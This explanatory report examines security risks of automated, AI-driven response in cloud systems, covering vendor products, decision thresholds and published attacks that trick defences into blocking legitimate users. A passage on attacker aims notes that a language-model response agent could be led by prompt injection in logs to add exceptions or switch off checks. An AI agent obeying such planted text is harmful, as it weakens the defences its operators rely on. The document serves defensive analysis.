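# Security Risks of AI-Driven Adaptive Security Policies in Cloud Infrastructure

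## What are adaptive security policies, and how do they act on a cloud?

An adaptive security policy is a rule or model that automatically changes security controls as observed conditions change. These controls, which are common to all computer networks, determine who may sign in, what an account may do afterwards, which web traffic reaches a service, and which machines may exchange data. In a cloud, where an organisation rents computers, storage and software from a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, nearly all of these controls are settings that a program can read and rewrite over the network. Software that detects something suspicious can therefore act on it within seconds, at any hour, by blocking an address, suspending an account or cutting off a machine. Changing a live system in this way, without a person taking the step, is called an automated response.

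Most earlier uses of AI in this field automated only detection. Alerts went to a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's alerts and handles incidents, and its analysts chose what to do. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) argues that fast detection achieves little if nobody acts before the attackers reach their goal. Its example is HermeticWiper, a program that stops a computer from starting up, which Russian attackers released against Ukraine on the eve of the invasion of February 2022. Engineers had analysed and named it within hours, but it was still disabling computers at least a month later. Automated response is meant to shorten that delay, and the main objection to it is the damage a fast mistake could do.

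### One login, from record to response

Suppose an employee's password has leaked, and someone tries it at three in the morning from a country where the employee has never worked. The identity service, which holds the organisation's accounts and checks every sign-in, records the time, network address and device of the attempt. This record is part of the system's telemetry, which consists of the logs, metrics and request traces the system collects about its own operation.

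The system then scores the risk of the request. Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies* describes how this works in Entra, the company's identity service. While a person is signing in, Entra weighs hundreds of signals and produces a risk level, which represents the probability that the request is unauthorised. Entra also keeps a separate score for each user across sign-ins, which rises when, say, the user's password turns up in a leak. The risk level then goes to Conditional Access, the part of Entra that holds the organisation's own rules for signing in. One rule might require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, whenever the risk is medium or high, while another might block the attempt.

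The administrator chooses the risk level at which a rule applies, and Microsoft acknowledges the trade-off. Rules that apply only at high risk interrupt few people, but they may miss an intruder whose sign-in scored medium. Lower thresholds interrupt more people, and outright blocking sometimes stops legitimate users from working, so Microsoft prefers a check that the user can pass. Anyone who supplies the second proof, or changes the password if the rule requires it, clears the risk without an administrator's review. The result is then used in the next risk score, creating a feedback loop. An intruder who has both the user's phone and password can therefore clear the risk too.

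So far, no stored setting has changed; only the outcome of the administrator's rule varies with the score. Stronger responses do change settings. If the intruder gets in and starts to move towards other accounts and machines, a Microsoft service called automatic attack disruption can disable the stolen account. According to Microsoft, if the account exists only in the cloud, a Microsoft-managed application inside Entra checks roles and permissions and then disables the account. The account then cannot sign in to anything that relies on Entra, which could be one mailbox or every system the company runs.

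### Why one command reaches so far

Every large cloud has a management interface, a set of commands for creating, changing and deleting whatever a customer keeps there. People usually reach it through a web page, and software sends the commands directly. The cloud's services read permissions and settings from a central store, so one edit takes effect everywhere the setting applies. The blast radius of a wrong action is the number of users, machines or services it can affect.

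Amazon's cloud division, AWS, scans public code repositories and other open sources for access keys, the strings of characters that customers' software uses to identify itself to the cloud. When AWS finds a key, it automatically attaches a ready-made quarantine policy to the user who owns it, then immediately notifies the customer. Attaching the policy takes a single command. Elastic's *AWS IAM CompromisedKeyQuarantine Policy Attached to User*, a detection rule for security teams, searches the logs for that command.

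AWS presents the quarantine as a compromise: it leaves the key alive so that production systems keep running, and forbids only what a thief would want to do. The text of the policy bears this out in part. The version that AWS last edited in March 2026 denies close to a hundred kinds of action across every resource, among them starting virtual machines, creating users and calling AI models through Amazon's Bedrock service. But it also denies reading files from S3, Amazon's main storage service, and writing entries to the log service. If a thousand servers share the exposed key and use it to load their data from S3, all thousand lose that data on one command. (Sharing a key so widely is bad practice, and exactly the sort of practice that goes with leaving keys in public code.)

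A response can have a large blast radius because of shared permissions or because it is designed to spread. Microsoft advertises that when its Defender software detects the start of an attack on one device, it stops the campaign there and protects all the organisation's other devices at the same time. A related feature, predictive shielding, also restricts assets that the attack has not yet reached. Microsoft's examples are containing the accounts most at risk and hardening Group Policy, which administrators use to push settings to many Windows machines at once.

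Microsoft (2026) describes a case at an educational institution with more than two thousand devices, where the attacker also tried to use Group Policy to switch off security controls and to schedule ransomware, which encrypts files and demands a ransom for them. Before the ransomware went out, Defender hardened 700 devices against such changes, based on a prediction about where the attacker would go next. Microsoft adds that the software blocked about 97 per cent of the attempted encryption, though this is a vendor's figure for one favourable case. A mistaken prediction would have changed the settings on just as many devices.

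### Four kinds of decision-maker

An adaptive policy needs a mechanism for choosing an action based on telemetry. The oldest is the playbook, a fixed sequence of response steps written in advance and run when an alert fires. The AWS quarantine is a nearly pure example, with one trigger and one prepared response. Commercial platforms for "security orchestration, automation and response" let customers write their own playbooks, and AWS customers can set theirs to run when AWS reports an exposed key, so that one automated response triggers another. A playbook is easy to audit because it does the same thing every time. Attackers can also exploit this predictability, and they can read the full text of the quarantine policy because AWS has published it.

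Most current products add statistics. They either learn a baseline of normal behaviour and score new behaviour by how far it departs from that baseline, or combine many signals into a risk score, as Entra does. Google Cloud Armor, which filters web requests before they reach a customer's servers, is an unusually detailed example of the baseline method. Its Adaptive Protection feature needs at least an hour of training to form a baseline for each backend service, a group of servers that handles one kind of request. When traffic departs sharply from the baseline, the software looks for values that are common in the suspicious requests and rare in ordinary ones, such as a browser name, a country, or the page a visitor claims to have come from. In an example from Google Cloud's *Adaptive Protection overview*, a certain referring site is listed in 60 per cent of the attack requests and 1 per cent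 of baseline traffic, and 95 per cent of all requests that list it belong to the attack. Blocking requests with that value would stop 60 per cent of the attack, but also 1 per cent of normal traffic.

The software then writes a blocking rule from such values. Normally an administrator decides whether to use it, but a customer can add a placeholder rule that lets the software deploy its own suggestions. Google Cloud's *Automatically deploy Adaptive Protection suggested rules* lists the default conditions. The model's confidence that the traffic is an attack must exceed 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rule must catch less than 1 per cent of baseline traffic, both on the service under attack and across everything the same security policy covers. Once both conditions hold, the software deploys the rule when the load on the service passes 0.8. The action against an identified attacker expires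 after two hours.

These tests are fairly easy to pass. The referring-site rule would fail, since its 1 per cent is not below the 1 per cent limit, but a slightly narrower rule would pass. On a service that normally receives ten million requests an hour, a rule can catch nearly 100,000 legitimate ones and still qualify. The harm depends on the action the customer has chosen, which can be a block, a puzzle for the visitor to solve or a limit on the rate of requests.

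Automatic attack disruption scores whole incidents and acts on machines as well as accounts. According to Microsoft, the service joins signals from devices, identities, email and applications into a single incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them. Containing a device blocks its communication with the rest of the network. A newer action, available to customers in preview before its general release, temporarily isolates the compromised machine itself from most network traffic but keeps its link to the security services open so that analysts can investigate. The models behind these decisions include graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models.

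Microsoft reports a confidence of 99 per cent or higher for containment actions. Confidence here means the precision of its detectors, so roughly one action in a hundred, at most, would be based on a false positive, an alert or response triggered by harmless activity. The figure is Microsoft's own and comes from production data, in which most intruders were presumably trying to avoid the detectors. It is weak evidence of how the detectors would perform against someone who wants to trigger them.

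Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written link between score and action with a learned one. A program, called the agent, observes a simulated network, picks an action, and receives a number that rates the result. Over many rounds, a learning procedure shifts the agent towards actions that earn higher numbers. The result is a "policy" in the technical sense, a mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. Engineers don't write the rule for when to isolate a machine, and they can't simply read it from the trained policy.

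Reinforcement learning is hard to scale to real networks. Lohn and colleagues calculate that ten computers with ten programs each, and ten security settings per program, give a thousand possible actions, about three times as many as the board game Go offers on a turn. The simulations are far smaller than real networks. The second CAGE challenge, a public competition, had thirteen computers and 158 defensive actions, and the winning entry considered only 36 of them. Its neural networks had 20,938 parameters in total (the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned), compared with 8.2 million in the Go program AlphaGo. After 23 interviews and two literature reviews, Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use as of June 2023. That finding is more than three years old, but Microsoft does not list reinforcement learning among the methods behind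 attack disruption. It seems fair to treat such policies as research in 2026, though vendors rarely describe everything they run.

Response agents, the newest of the four, are language models that use tools to investigate alerts or faults and to propose or carry out changes. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with classical monitoring, which checks fixed streams of data against fixed thresholds. An agent can keep earlier events in memory, fetch more logs when an alert looks serious, and widen its search to related users and machines. The survey names Microsoft Security Copilot, Exabeam Copilot and Cymulate AI Copilot as commercial systems that support tasks such as sorting phishing reports and responding to incidents.

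In the documented products, these agents have less authority than the word "agent" suggests. Microsoft's Conditional Access optimization agent, which Microsoft describes as generally available, runs every 24 hours and looks for new users and applications that the organisation's sign-in rules don't cover. Microsoft says the agent can create new rules only in report-only mode, where the system logs what a rule would have done but blocks nobody. It changes an existing rule only after an administrator approves. Microsoft also lists two agents in preview, one that investigates risky identities and one with permission to disable applications. Language-model agents are therefore in commercial use in 2026, but mostly as advisers, and most automated actions are still triggered by playbooks and scores.

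### How much authority the software has

The kind of decision-maker doesn't determine how much authority it has. Lazer and colleagues reproduce a five-level scale, from a model that returns fixed outputs to one that plans, acts and learns continuously, with security risk rising at each level. But the scale mainly measures sophistication, and a ten-line playbook with permission to suspend every account in a company can do more damage than a very sophisticated agent that can only write memos. The damage a wrong decision can do depends more on the decision-maker's authority, which can be divided into four levels.

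At the lowest level, the software only recommends changes. Cloud Armor works this way unless the customer turns on automatic deployment. Its alert contains a suggested rule, which a person applies by copying it or clicking a button. Even then, Google Cloud strongly recommends running the rule in preview first, which logs matches without acting on them. At the next level, the software prepares a change and waits for approval, as Microsoft's agent does with existing rules. This arrangement is called a human in the loop.

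Attack disruption acts under supervision. It contains the machine or disables the account at once and marks the incident with a yellow banner. The security team is "on the loop", meaning that it is not asked beforehand but can stop a step or undo any action. At the highest level the software acts alone, as Entra does when it challenges or refuses a sign-in, and as Cloud Armor does once automatic deployment is on. Which of these two levels applies depends on the customer's staff as much as on the product, because attack disruption acts alone until morning if nobody reads the incident queue at night.

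Product settings can make the levels even harder to tell apart. Microsoft lets customers assign groups of devices to full automation, semi-automation or no automated response. It states that attack disruption acts without manual approval even under semi-automation, although the name could suggest that a person approves each step. Only the "no automated response" setting exempts a group, and Microsoft advises against using it for more than a limited number of devices.

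Some products also mix levels of autonomy within one task. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes how a new sign-in rule spreads through an organisation in five phases, from small, low-risk groups to larger, riskier ones. An administrator accepts the plan and starts each phase, but if the rule blocks more than 10 per cent of sign-ins in any phase, the software halts the rollout and returns the rule to report-only mode without asking. This is a sensible way to avoid locking out staff, but it means that the step taken without approval is the one that weakens the defence. Lohn and colleagues want policymakers to set thresholds for this kind of permission, matched to the risk of each decision. They compare these thresholds to the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars.

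### What an attacker can aim for

All of these mechanisms base their decisions on telemetry, some of which outsiders produce. Anyone who can reach a public website can choose the browser name and referring page that the site logs, and anyone who knows a username can produce failed logins under it. Telemetry injection is the use of a system's ordinary public interface to make it record chosen content, and it requires no break-in. In Cloud Armor, an attacker's input can affect the defence in few steps, because Google Cloud builds the attack signature from values in the incoming traffic and the blocking rule from that signature.

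In an induced false positive, an attacker deliberately triggers a harmful response from the defender's own system. For example, hostile-looking traffic that shares its browser name and region with real customers could lead the software to write a rule that blocks those customers. An attacker may instead try to prevent a warranted response, either by keeping each action below the threshold or by feeding the system so much slightly odd activity that the baseline shifts and the attack looks normal.

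The attacker's remaining aim is to redirect the response towards a weaker configuration. The change may look like a repair, but it leaves the system easier to attack than before. As a hypothetical example, if the phased rollout counts sign-ins that an attacker makes with stolen passwords towards its 10 per cent limit, enough of them would return the new rule to report-only mode, where it stops nobody. A response agent with permission to edit access rules gives an attacker more ways to do this, because it reads free text as well as numbers. The attacker may be able to plant instructions in that text (prompt injection) that lead the agent to add an exception or switch off a check.

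## When is it worth responding without waiting for a person?

The simplest precaution against an attacker who steers an automated response is to have a person approve each change first. The usual argument against this is that approval takes time, and intruders now do their damage before anyone has read the alert. But the case for skipping approval also depends on how many alerts are real and how much harm a wrong action does.

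### How fast intruders move

Most published figures on how fast intruders move come from companies that investigate break-ins for customers, and each company times a different part of the intrusion. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average "breakout time" for criminal groups, measured from first access to the move onto another system, was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says the average was 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. The average excludes state espionage and any intruders whom defenders stopped on the first machine.

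Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) measures a longer period, from first access to the moment data leaves the organisation. In the fastest of more than 750 major incidents, this took 72 minutes. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), a reprint of the company's announcement, specifies that these were the quickest quarter of intrusions between October 2024 and September 2025. The figure a year earlier was 285 minutes. The sample includes only incidents serious enough for the victim to call for help.

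Some criminals break in and then pass their access to a second group, which steals or encrypts the data. Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business, found that the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, so 22 seconds is how long it takes before the second group can start work, and the damage comes later. The hand-off pattern also appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that human-speed triage, the sorting of alerts by urgency, is now obsolete.

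The fastest timings for cloud attacks come from single cases. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs an intrusion into an AWS account on 28 November 2025, in which the attacker went from stolen credentials to administrator privileges in eight minutes. In August 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) described a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Another attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes to AI models that the victim was paying for. CrowdStrike's report covers the year to 30 June 2026. It counts automated attacks for the first time, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), so its totals aren't directly comparable with those in earlier editions.

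Many intruders are slow. Kutscher gives a median "dwell time", the time an intruder is inside before being detected, of 14 days in 2025, up from 11. For espionage it was 122 days. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) found that 45 per cent of the cloud intrusions it examined from the second half of 2025 ended in data theft with no immediate attempt at extortion, often after a long stay. Ransomware accounted for 3 per cent. One group with links to Iran kept its access for more than two years. But dwell time ends at detection, so a long dwell time mostly means that no useful alert fired, and a faster response to alerts would not have shortened it.

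An intruder can reach administrator rights or valuable data within minutes, and the first alert seldom shows whether the intruder is moving that fast. This is a reasonable case for letting some responses run without approval. Companies that sell automated defence also make this case, but their own data support a cheaper remedy as well. Palo Alto Networks found that misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage materially helped the attacker in over 90 per cent of its incidents. Fixing these weaknesses works against both fast and slow intruders, and it doesn't depend on anyone making a decision in the first few minutes.

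### When acting beats doing nothing

Suppose an alert fires and the software can take one particular action, such as suspending an account. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, B the loss that the action prevents if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)C, so it beats doing nothing when

pB > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

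p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the threshold, which depends only on the ratio of C to B. If a wrong action does a twentieth as much harm as a right one prevents, as might be true of asking a user for a second proof of identity, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. If the two harms are equal, as they might be when the action cuts off access to a hospital's patient records, the threshold is 50 per cent.

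The value of p is usually much lower than the detector's accuracy suggests. Axelsson (1999) introduced this point to the field in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using a medical example. In the example, a test is right 99 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that the false positives far outnumber the true ones. People tend to leave the rarity of the disease (its base rate) out of the estimate, which is the base-rate fallacy.

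Now take a cloud service with a million sessions, of which one in 10,000 is malicious. Its detector catches 99 per cent of malicious sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. The 100 malicious sessions produce 99 alerts, and the 999,900 harmless ones produce about 1,000. By Bayes' theorem,

p = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09,

so about 9 per cent of alerts are real. That is enough to justify the action with the 4.8 per cent threshold, and nowhere near enough for the one that needs 50.

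Axelsson's own scenario is bleaker. A small site writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. With the same 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, about 2 per cent of alarms are real even if the detector misses nothing. To make two thirds of them real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about one in 100,000. Catching more intrusions changes this share much less. At that lower false-alarm rate, 58 per cent of alarms are real even if the detector catches only 70 per cent of intrusions. Axelsson admitted that his base rates were subjective, and those in the cloud example are invented too.

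He worried that the security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Software will keep responding to them, and if nobody has set the threshold properly, it will carry out all thousand wrong actions. Harmless alerts may also be increasing. CrowdStrike's August report found that AI agents running in customers' systems set off 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as manual activity did, which makes malicious behaviour harder to tell from expected behaviour.

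Automatic action is easier to justify when a vendor limits it to a small set of very strong alerts. At the 99 per cent precision Microsoft claims for its containment actions, acting is worthwhile until a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a correct action prevents. Kutscher, by contrast, wants security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, because a hand-off may be seconds away. If more of those minor alerts are harmless, p is lower for them, and they justify only actions that do little harm when wrong.

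### When acting at once beats asking first

So far the alternative to acting has been doing nothing. The more common alternative is to put a person in the loop, which costs time and wages but catches some mistakes. Let the review take time d, let a real intrusion cost λ (the Greek letter lambda) for each unit of time it continues, and let the review itself cost w. Suppose reviewers stop a share r of the wrong actions and never stop a right one. The average results are then

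acting at once: pB − (1 − p)C

reviewing first: p(B − λd) − (1 − p)(1 − r)C − w

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves pλd + w − r(1 − p)C. Acting at once is therefore better when

pλd + w > r(1 − p)C.

Responding without waiting for a person is worth it when the expected damage during the wait, plus the reviewer's time, outweighs the harm from the wrong actions that the reviewer would stop.

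Some made-up amounts show how much the intruder's speed matters. Suppose B is 100,000 dollars, C is 5,000, p is still 9 per cent, and a review costs 50 dollars and stops 90 per cent of wrong actions. If the whole loss builds up evenly over 72 minutes, the fast end of Palo Alto Networks' cases, acting at once is better if review takes longer than about 32 minutes. If the same loss builds up over 14 days, review is better even if it takes six days. Shahar (2026), in *AI Has Turned Cloud Risk Into a Race*, argues that a six-hour human response may no longer be acceptable. Shahar works for a company that sells automated cloud defence, but he is right about the first intruder, who would have done all the damage by then. With the second, waiting six hours adds about 160 dollars in expected damage, while the review saves about 4,100.

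Real losses rarely build up evenly. In the five-minute theft CrowdStrike described, nearly all the damage came at the start, so a reviewer who arrived after ten minutes would have prevented little more than one who arrived after an hour. The assumption that reviewers never block a correct action also overstates the benefit of human review.

Review doesn't automatically make an expensive action safe, either. If C equals B, at 100,000 dollars each, acting at once is a clear mistake, with an expected gain of 9,000 dollars and an expected harm of 91,000. Even if reviewers answer instantly, reviewing first is better than doing nothing only if they stop more than 90 per cent of the wrong actions. Against the 72-minute intruder, with a half-hour review, they would have to stop more than 94 per cent. Whether real reviewers come close to that has to be measured, and a team whose reviewers fall short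 is better off taking a less drastic action or none.

Lowering C, the harm a mistaken response would do, often helps more than speeding up the reviewer. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion piece in favour of machine-speed defence, sets four conditions for it: context, constraint, reversibility and transparency. Constraint and reversibility both limit the harm from a mistake. An operator can also split the response, so that the software demands a second proof of identity immediately while a person decides whether to disable the account.

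### When the attacker picks the alert and the target

These calculations all assume that p depends only on the detector and its surroundings, so an operator can estimate it from last month's alerts. This works when false alerts are accidental, but an attacker who can trigger alerts on purpose, for instance by entering wrong passwords for somebody else's account, can lower p. If a share f of all alerts is forged, p falls to p(1 − f).

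If attackers in the cloud example forge as many alerts as the detector already produces, about 1,100 per million sessions, half of all alerts are forged and p drops from 9 to 4.5 per cent. That is just below the 4.8 per cent threshold, so the low-impact action is no longer worth taking automatically. About 980 forgeries per million sessions, less than a thousandth of the service's traffic, are enough to bring p down to the threshold. The detector itself is no worse, and its false-alarm rate on ordinary users is unchanged.

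Forged alerts do harm only if the response affects a legitimate user. One that gets the attacker's own throwaway address blocked does the defender almost no harm. But when forgeries point at real users, the attacker benefits whether the software keeps acting, which does more harm than good on average, or the operator switches the action off, which lets the 99 real intrusions go ahead.

Adding review also gets harder. Doubling the number of alerts doubles the reviewing work and, with the same staff, lengthens the queue, so d rises for real intrusions too. Shahar makes a similar point about attackers who use alert noise as cover. A forger also has reason to make the alert convincing to a person, which would lower r.

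C, the harm from a wrong response, is even less reliable than p. An operator who estimates it from past mistakes gets an average over the users the detector misjudged, and most users are not very important. But an attacker picks the target, which might be the payment service on the busiest day of the year, or the account of the only administrator who could reverse the response, locked just as a real intrusion begins elsewhere. In that last case, C includes part of the damage from the intrusion.

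A few forged alerts can make automatic response lose money overall while barely changing p, the share of alerts that are real intrusions. In the cloud example, twenty forged alerts lower p from 9.0 to 8.8 per cent, which is still well above the threshold, and nobody watching the overall figures would notice. If each of the twenty locks an account whose loss costs a million dollars, the total loss is 20 million. Automatic action on all the other alerts gains a little under 5 million, if each intrusion stopped saves 100,000 dollars and each ordinary mistake costs 5,000.

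Automating a response can lower the p that justified it, because anyone who wants an account locked then has a reason to forge an alert that locks it within seconds. A trial period without attackers won't reveal this. A more cautious operator would set C according to the most expensive target the software has permission to touch. If B is still 100,000 dollars and the software can lock a million-dollar account, the threshold is 91 per cent instead of 4.8. Removing the software's access to that account lowers the threshold again.

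## Can attackers make the system block legitimate users and services?

Forged alerts are a serious threat only if attackers can produce them with little effort and aim them at other people. Researchers have published ways to do this since the 1990s, mostly against simpler tools than today's cloud products. The older cases are still a good guide to induced false positives because they document every step, and most of the mistakes they exploited can also occur in a cloud.

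### Forged addresses

Network intrusion detection systems in the 1990s inspected copies of network traffic and raised an alarm when they recognised an attack. Most commercial ones could also close the connection or add the sender's address to a router's block list. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, pointed out that a sender can put almost any source address on a packet. Some attacks, such as a flood of packets that need no answer, work just as well with a false address, so an attacker can use them to make the system block an address of their choice. The paper's example is the network's DNS servers, which translate names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Blocking them cuts users off from nearly every site, although every machine is still running.

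The damage from forged attacks depends on how the system responds. A system that only closes suspicious connections will rarely cut off more than the connections an attacker imitates. One that rewrites router filters stops real attackers more effectively, but it also lets a forger do more damage. Routers have room for a limited number of filter entries, so an attacker can fake enough attacks to fill them and leave no room to block a real one. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that some types of attack may never justify an automatic countermeasure, because anyone can carry them out from a false address without seeing the replies. This part of their paper is based on reasoning. Their tests of four commercial products measured which attacks the products reported and didn't cover what they would have blocked.

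Most traffic to a cloud service is harder to forge. Web requests and logins usually begin with a handshake, in which the server sends a hard-to-guess number to the client's stated address and the client has to acknowledge it. An attacker who gives a false address never receives the number, so a completed handshake is good evidence that the sender can receive traffic at that address. The defence has to check that the handshake took place, however. Ptacek and Newsham warned that a system that records data without a handshake would accept attacks on connections that never existed.

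### Forged log entries

Even when the connection is genuine, the defence may read the address from the wrong place. Cid (2007) demonstrated this in *Log injection* on three free tools that guard SSH, the standard way of logging in to a remote Unix machine. The tools count failed logins from each address in the server's log and block any address with too many.

DenyHosts, a tool that blocks addresses after repeated failed logins, had more than 6,000 users by the project's own count. Cid connected to a server it guarded and, in place of the greeting the protocol expects, sent text worded like the server's own message about a refused login, with someone else's address in it. The server rejected the greeting and logged the text in full, followed by Cid's real address. DenyHosts searched for its pattern anywhere in the line, so it matched the quoted text and counted a failed login against the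 address Cid had supplied. After five repeats, the default limit, it blocked that address. When Cid wrote "all" in place of an address, DenyHosts blocked everyone.

In an announcement quoted by Ormandy (2007) on the Full Disclosure mailing list, Cid notes that "all" also bypassed the tools' white lists, the addresses an operator has told them never to block. The fix was a single character that made the pattern match only at the end of a line. Ormandy objected that the attack was hardly new. He had reported similar flaws in 2006, had told the developers that there were bound to be more, and considered the software fundamentally flawed. Cid answered that the 2006 attacks put the false address in the username, which the developers had fixed, while his own attack used a different log message. Both had a point, because the developers had fixed the mistake in one field but left it in another.

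The developers of the other two tools, BlockHosts and fail2ban, issued patches. DenyHosts had no official patch when Cid published, but Grant's bug report, *CVE-2007-4323*, lists fixes released for the Linux versions Fedora, Gentoo and Ubuntu. Cid ran the attack on his own machines and reports no victims. He also wrote a competing tool, which he says was not vulnerable.

Cloud services usually store each part of a log entry in its own labelled field, which makes this particular mistake less likely. A closely related one concerns forwarding headers. Many websites sit behind a proxy, a server that receives each request and passes it on, so the website sees only the proxy's address. The proxy therefore adds a line to the request, called a header, that gives the visitor's address. Visitors can put the same header in their own requests. If the website believes whatever it finds there, an attacker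 can complete a perfectly normal connection and still have the failed logins counted against anyone. The remedy is to accept only the entry that the operator's own proxy added. (An AI agent that reads whole log entries as text is exposed to more than a false address.)

### Shared addresses

Attackers can get legitimate users blocked without faking an address if they can send requests from one those users share. Offices, mobile networks and VPN services routinely put hundreds or thousands of people behind one public address. Suppose a company has 400 staff behind one address, and its login service blocks any address for an hour after five failed logins in an hour. Five requests from that address would then lock out all 400 people for an hour, which is 80 person-hours of lost access per request. Forty requests would keep them locked out for an eight-hour working day.

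The attacker must send requests from that address, but a visitor on the office's guest Wi-Fi can often do so, as can anyone who controls one infected laptop. Raising the limit from five failures to a hundred barely helps, because a program can send a hundred requests in seconds. Counting failures separately for each combination of address and username helps more. Locking out all 400 staff then takes 2,000 requests, at five failures each, and staff can still sign in from a phone on another network.

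This narrower rule misses an attacker who tries one common password on each of the 400 accounts, because no combination ever reaches five failures. To catch that attack as well, an operator has to keep some limit on the address as a whole. A sensible response at that limit is to require a puzzle or a second proof of identity, which takes each of the 400 users only a few seconds.

### Locking an account by name

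With account lockout, the service counts wrong passwords for each username, regardless of the IP address they come from, and refuses further attempts once the count reaches a limit. Anyone who knows a username can lock that account, and usernames are often email addresses.

If a company with 2,000 accounts locks each one for 30 minutes after five wrong passwords, an attacker can keep every account locked by sending 10,000 requests every half-hour, or between five and six a second. A single computer can send that many, although an attacker would probably spread them over many addresses to avoid being blocked. The lockout still limits password guessing, as intended, to 240 attempts a day on each account. Shortening the lock to three minutes would mean the attacker had to send ten times as many requests to keep the accounts locked, but it would also allow ten times as many guesses.

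Smart lockout separates attackers' failed sign-ins from those of legitimate users, which a simple counter combines. Microsoft's Entra, for instance, keeps separate counts of failures from familiar and unfamiliar locations. A stranger who enters wrong passwords from abroad uses up only the unfamiliar count, so the employee can still sign in from their usual desk. In the worst case, an attacker who can use both counts gets twice as many guesses, which is a small drawback.

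Attackers can still lock out some people, including new employees, travellers, and an administrator who has to sign in from an unusual place to deal with a problem at night. An attacker inside the office network can also use up the failed sign-ins allowed from familiar locations. Smart lockout therefore works well against attempts to lock out the whole company, but less well against an attacker who targets one person at a particular time.

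Security systems usually require stronger evidence before they take stronger action. Microsoft's attack disruption combines signals from several systems before it disables an account, so a handful of wrong passwords shouldn't be enough. To make the account look compromised, an attacker would probably need the real password or control of one of the user's machines. An attacker with either can get the account disabled by deliberately acting suspiciously, but most intruders would gain more from using the account.

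### Publishing a key

An attacker can deliberately trigger AWS's quarantine of exposed keys. An intruder or a resentful former contractor who holds a company's access key can post it in a public code repository and wait for AWS to find it. The alert isn't a false positive, because the key really is public, but the attacker chooses when the quarantine happens and whom it affects.

The attacker may even gain the ability to cause an outage this way. A key that only permits reading files lets its holder copy data but not stop the company's servers. But once the key is public, the quarantine cuts off every server that uses the same identity from its data in S3. The attacker also loses the use of the key, so the move suits someone who wants disruption or has already finished copying.

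This attack is hypothetical. An AWS access key has two parts, an identifier and a secret, and many people may see the identifier because it appears in logs and in some temporary download links. Any of them could trigger a quarantine if the scanner checks only the identifier, but if it also confirms that the secret matches, only someone with the whole key could. Even if the identifier is enough, turning off the quarantine would be a poor response, because a published key would keep working for anyone who found it. Giving each service its own identity would limit the disruption from a published key to one service.

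### Blocking rules made from the attacker's traffic

Some defences go beyond blocking senders and write new rules from the traffic they see. In the early 2000s, researchers designed such systems to stop worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine faster than people can react. The systems collected suspicious traffic, looked for byte strings that recurred in it, and blocked all traffic containing those strings. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how to make such a system block ordinary requests. They called this an allergy attack because the system, like an allergic body, reacts to something harmless.

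They tested the attack on a system called Autograph, which treats a machine as a scanner, and its later traffic as suspicious, if too many of its connection attempts fail. First, the attacker's machines attempt connections that are certain to fail, so that Autograph marks them as scanners. Then they connect successfully and send pieces of the request the attacker wants blocked, such as the one a browser sends to open a particular page. Autograph finds these pieces recurring in suspicious traffic and turns them into blocking rules.

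Chung and Mok targeted three web pages at the University of Texas, using two attacking machines that sent 30 random pieces of the request over 50 connections each. To make the test harder, they first gave Autograph a list of strings that it must never block, taken from the target requests and five related pages. The attack evaded this list because a piece that starts in the middle of one listed string and ends in the middle of the next matches neither. When the pieces were at least as long as the shortest string Autograph would use, at least 80% of rounds produced a rule that blocked the target. Many of the rules would have blocked every request from Internet Explorer.

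The experiment was easier than a live attack because Chung and Mok played recorded attack traffic into Autograph with no ordinary traffic mixed in. They thought that using 20 machines instead of two would be enough to overcome ordinary traffic, but didn't test it. They also examined the designs of eight other systems on paper, and traced the weakness to picking out recurring strings without working out what those strings do in an attack.

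Comparing each new rule with normal traffic before using it does not stop Chung and Mok's second version of the attack. This version targets requests that nobody has made yet, so the check finds no normal traffic that matches the rule. For example, news sites put the date in their web addresses, and Microsoft numbered its security bulletins in order, so an attacker could predict next week's addresses and get them blocked in advance.

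Google Cloud Armor uses this kind of check when it deploys rules automatically. A suggested rule must match less than 1 per cent of baseline traffic. This limits how much legitimate traffic one rule can block, but an attacker may be able to choose which traffic that is. Suppose a partner company's software makes up 0.5 per cent of a service's requests and identifies itself with a distinctive user-agent string. A flood of requests carrying that string could lead Cloud Armor to write a rule that blocks the partner completely and still passes the check. A new version of a mobile app is an even better target on the day of its release, because its version name doesn't appear in the baseline.

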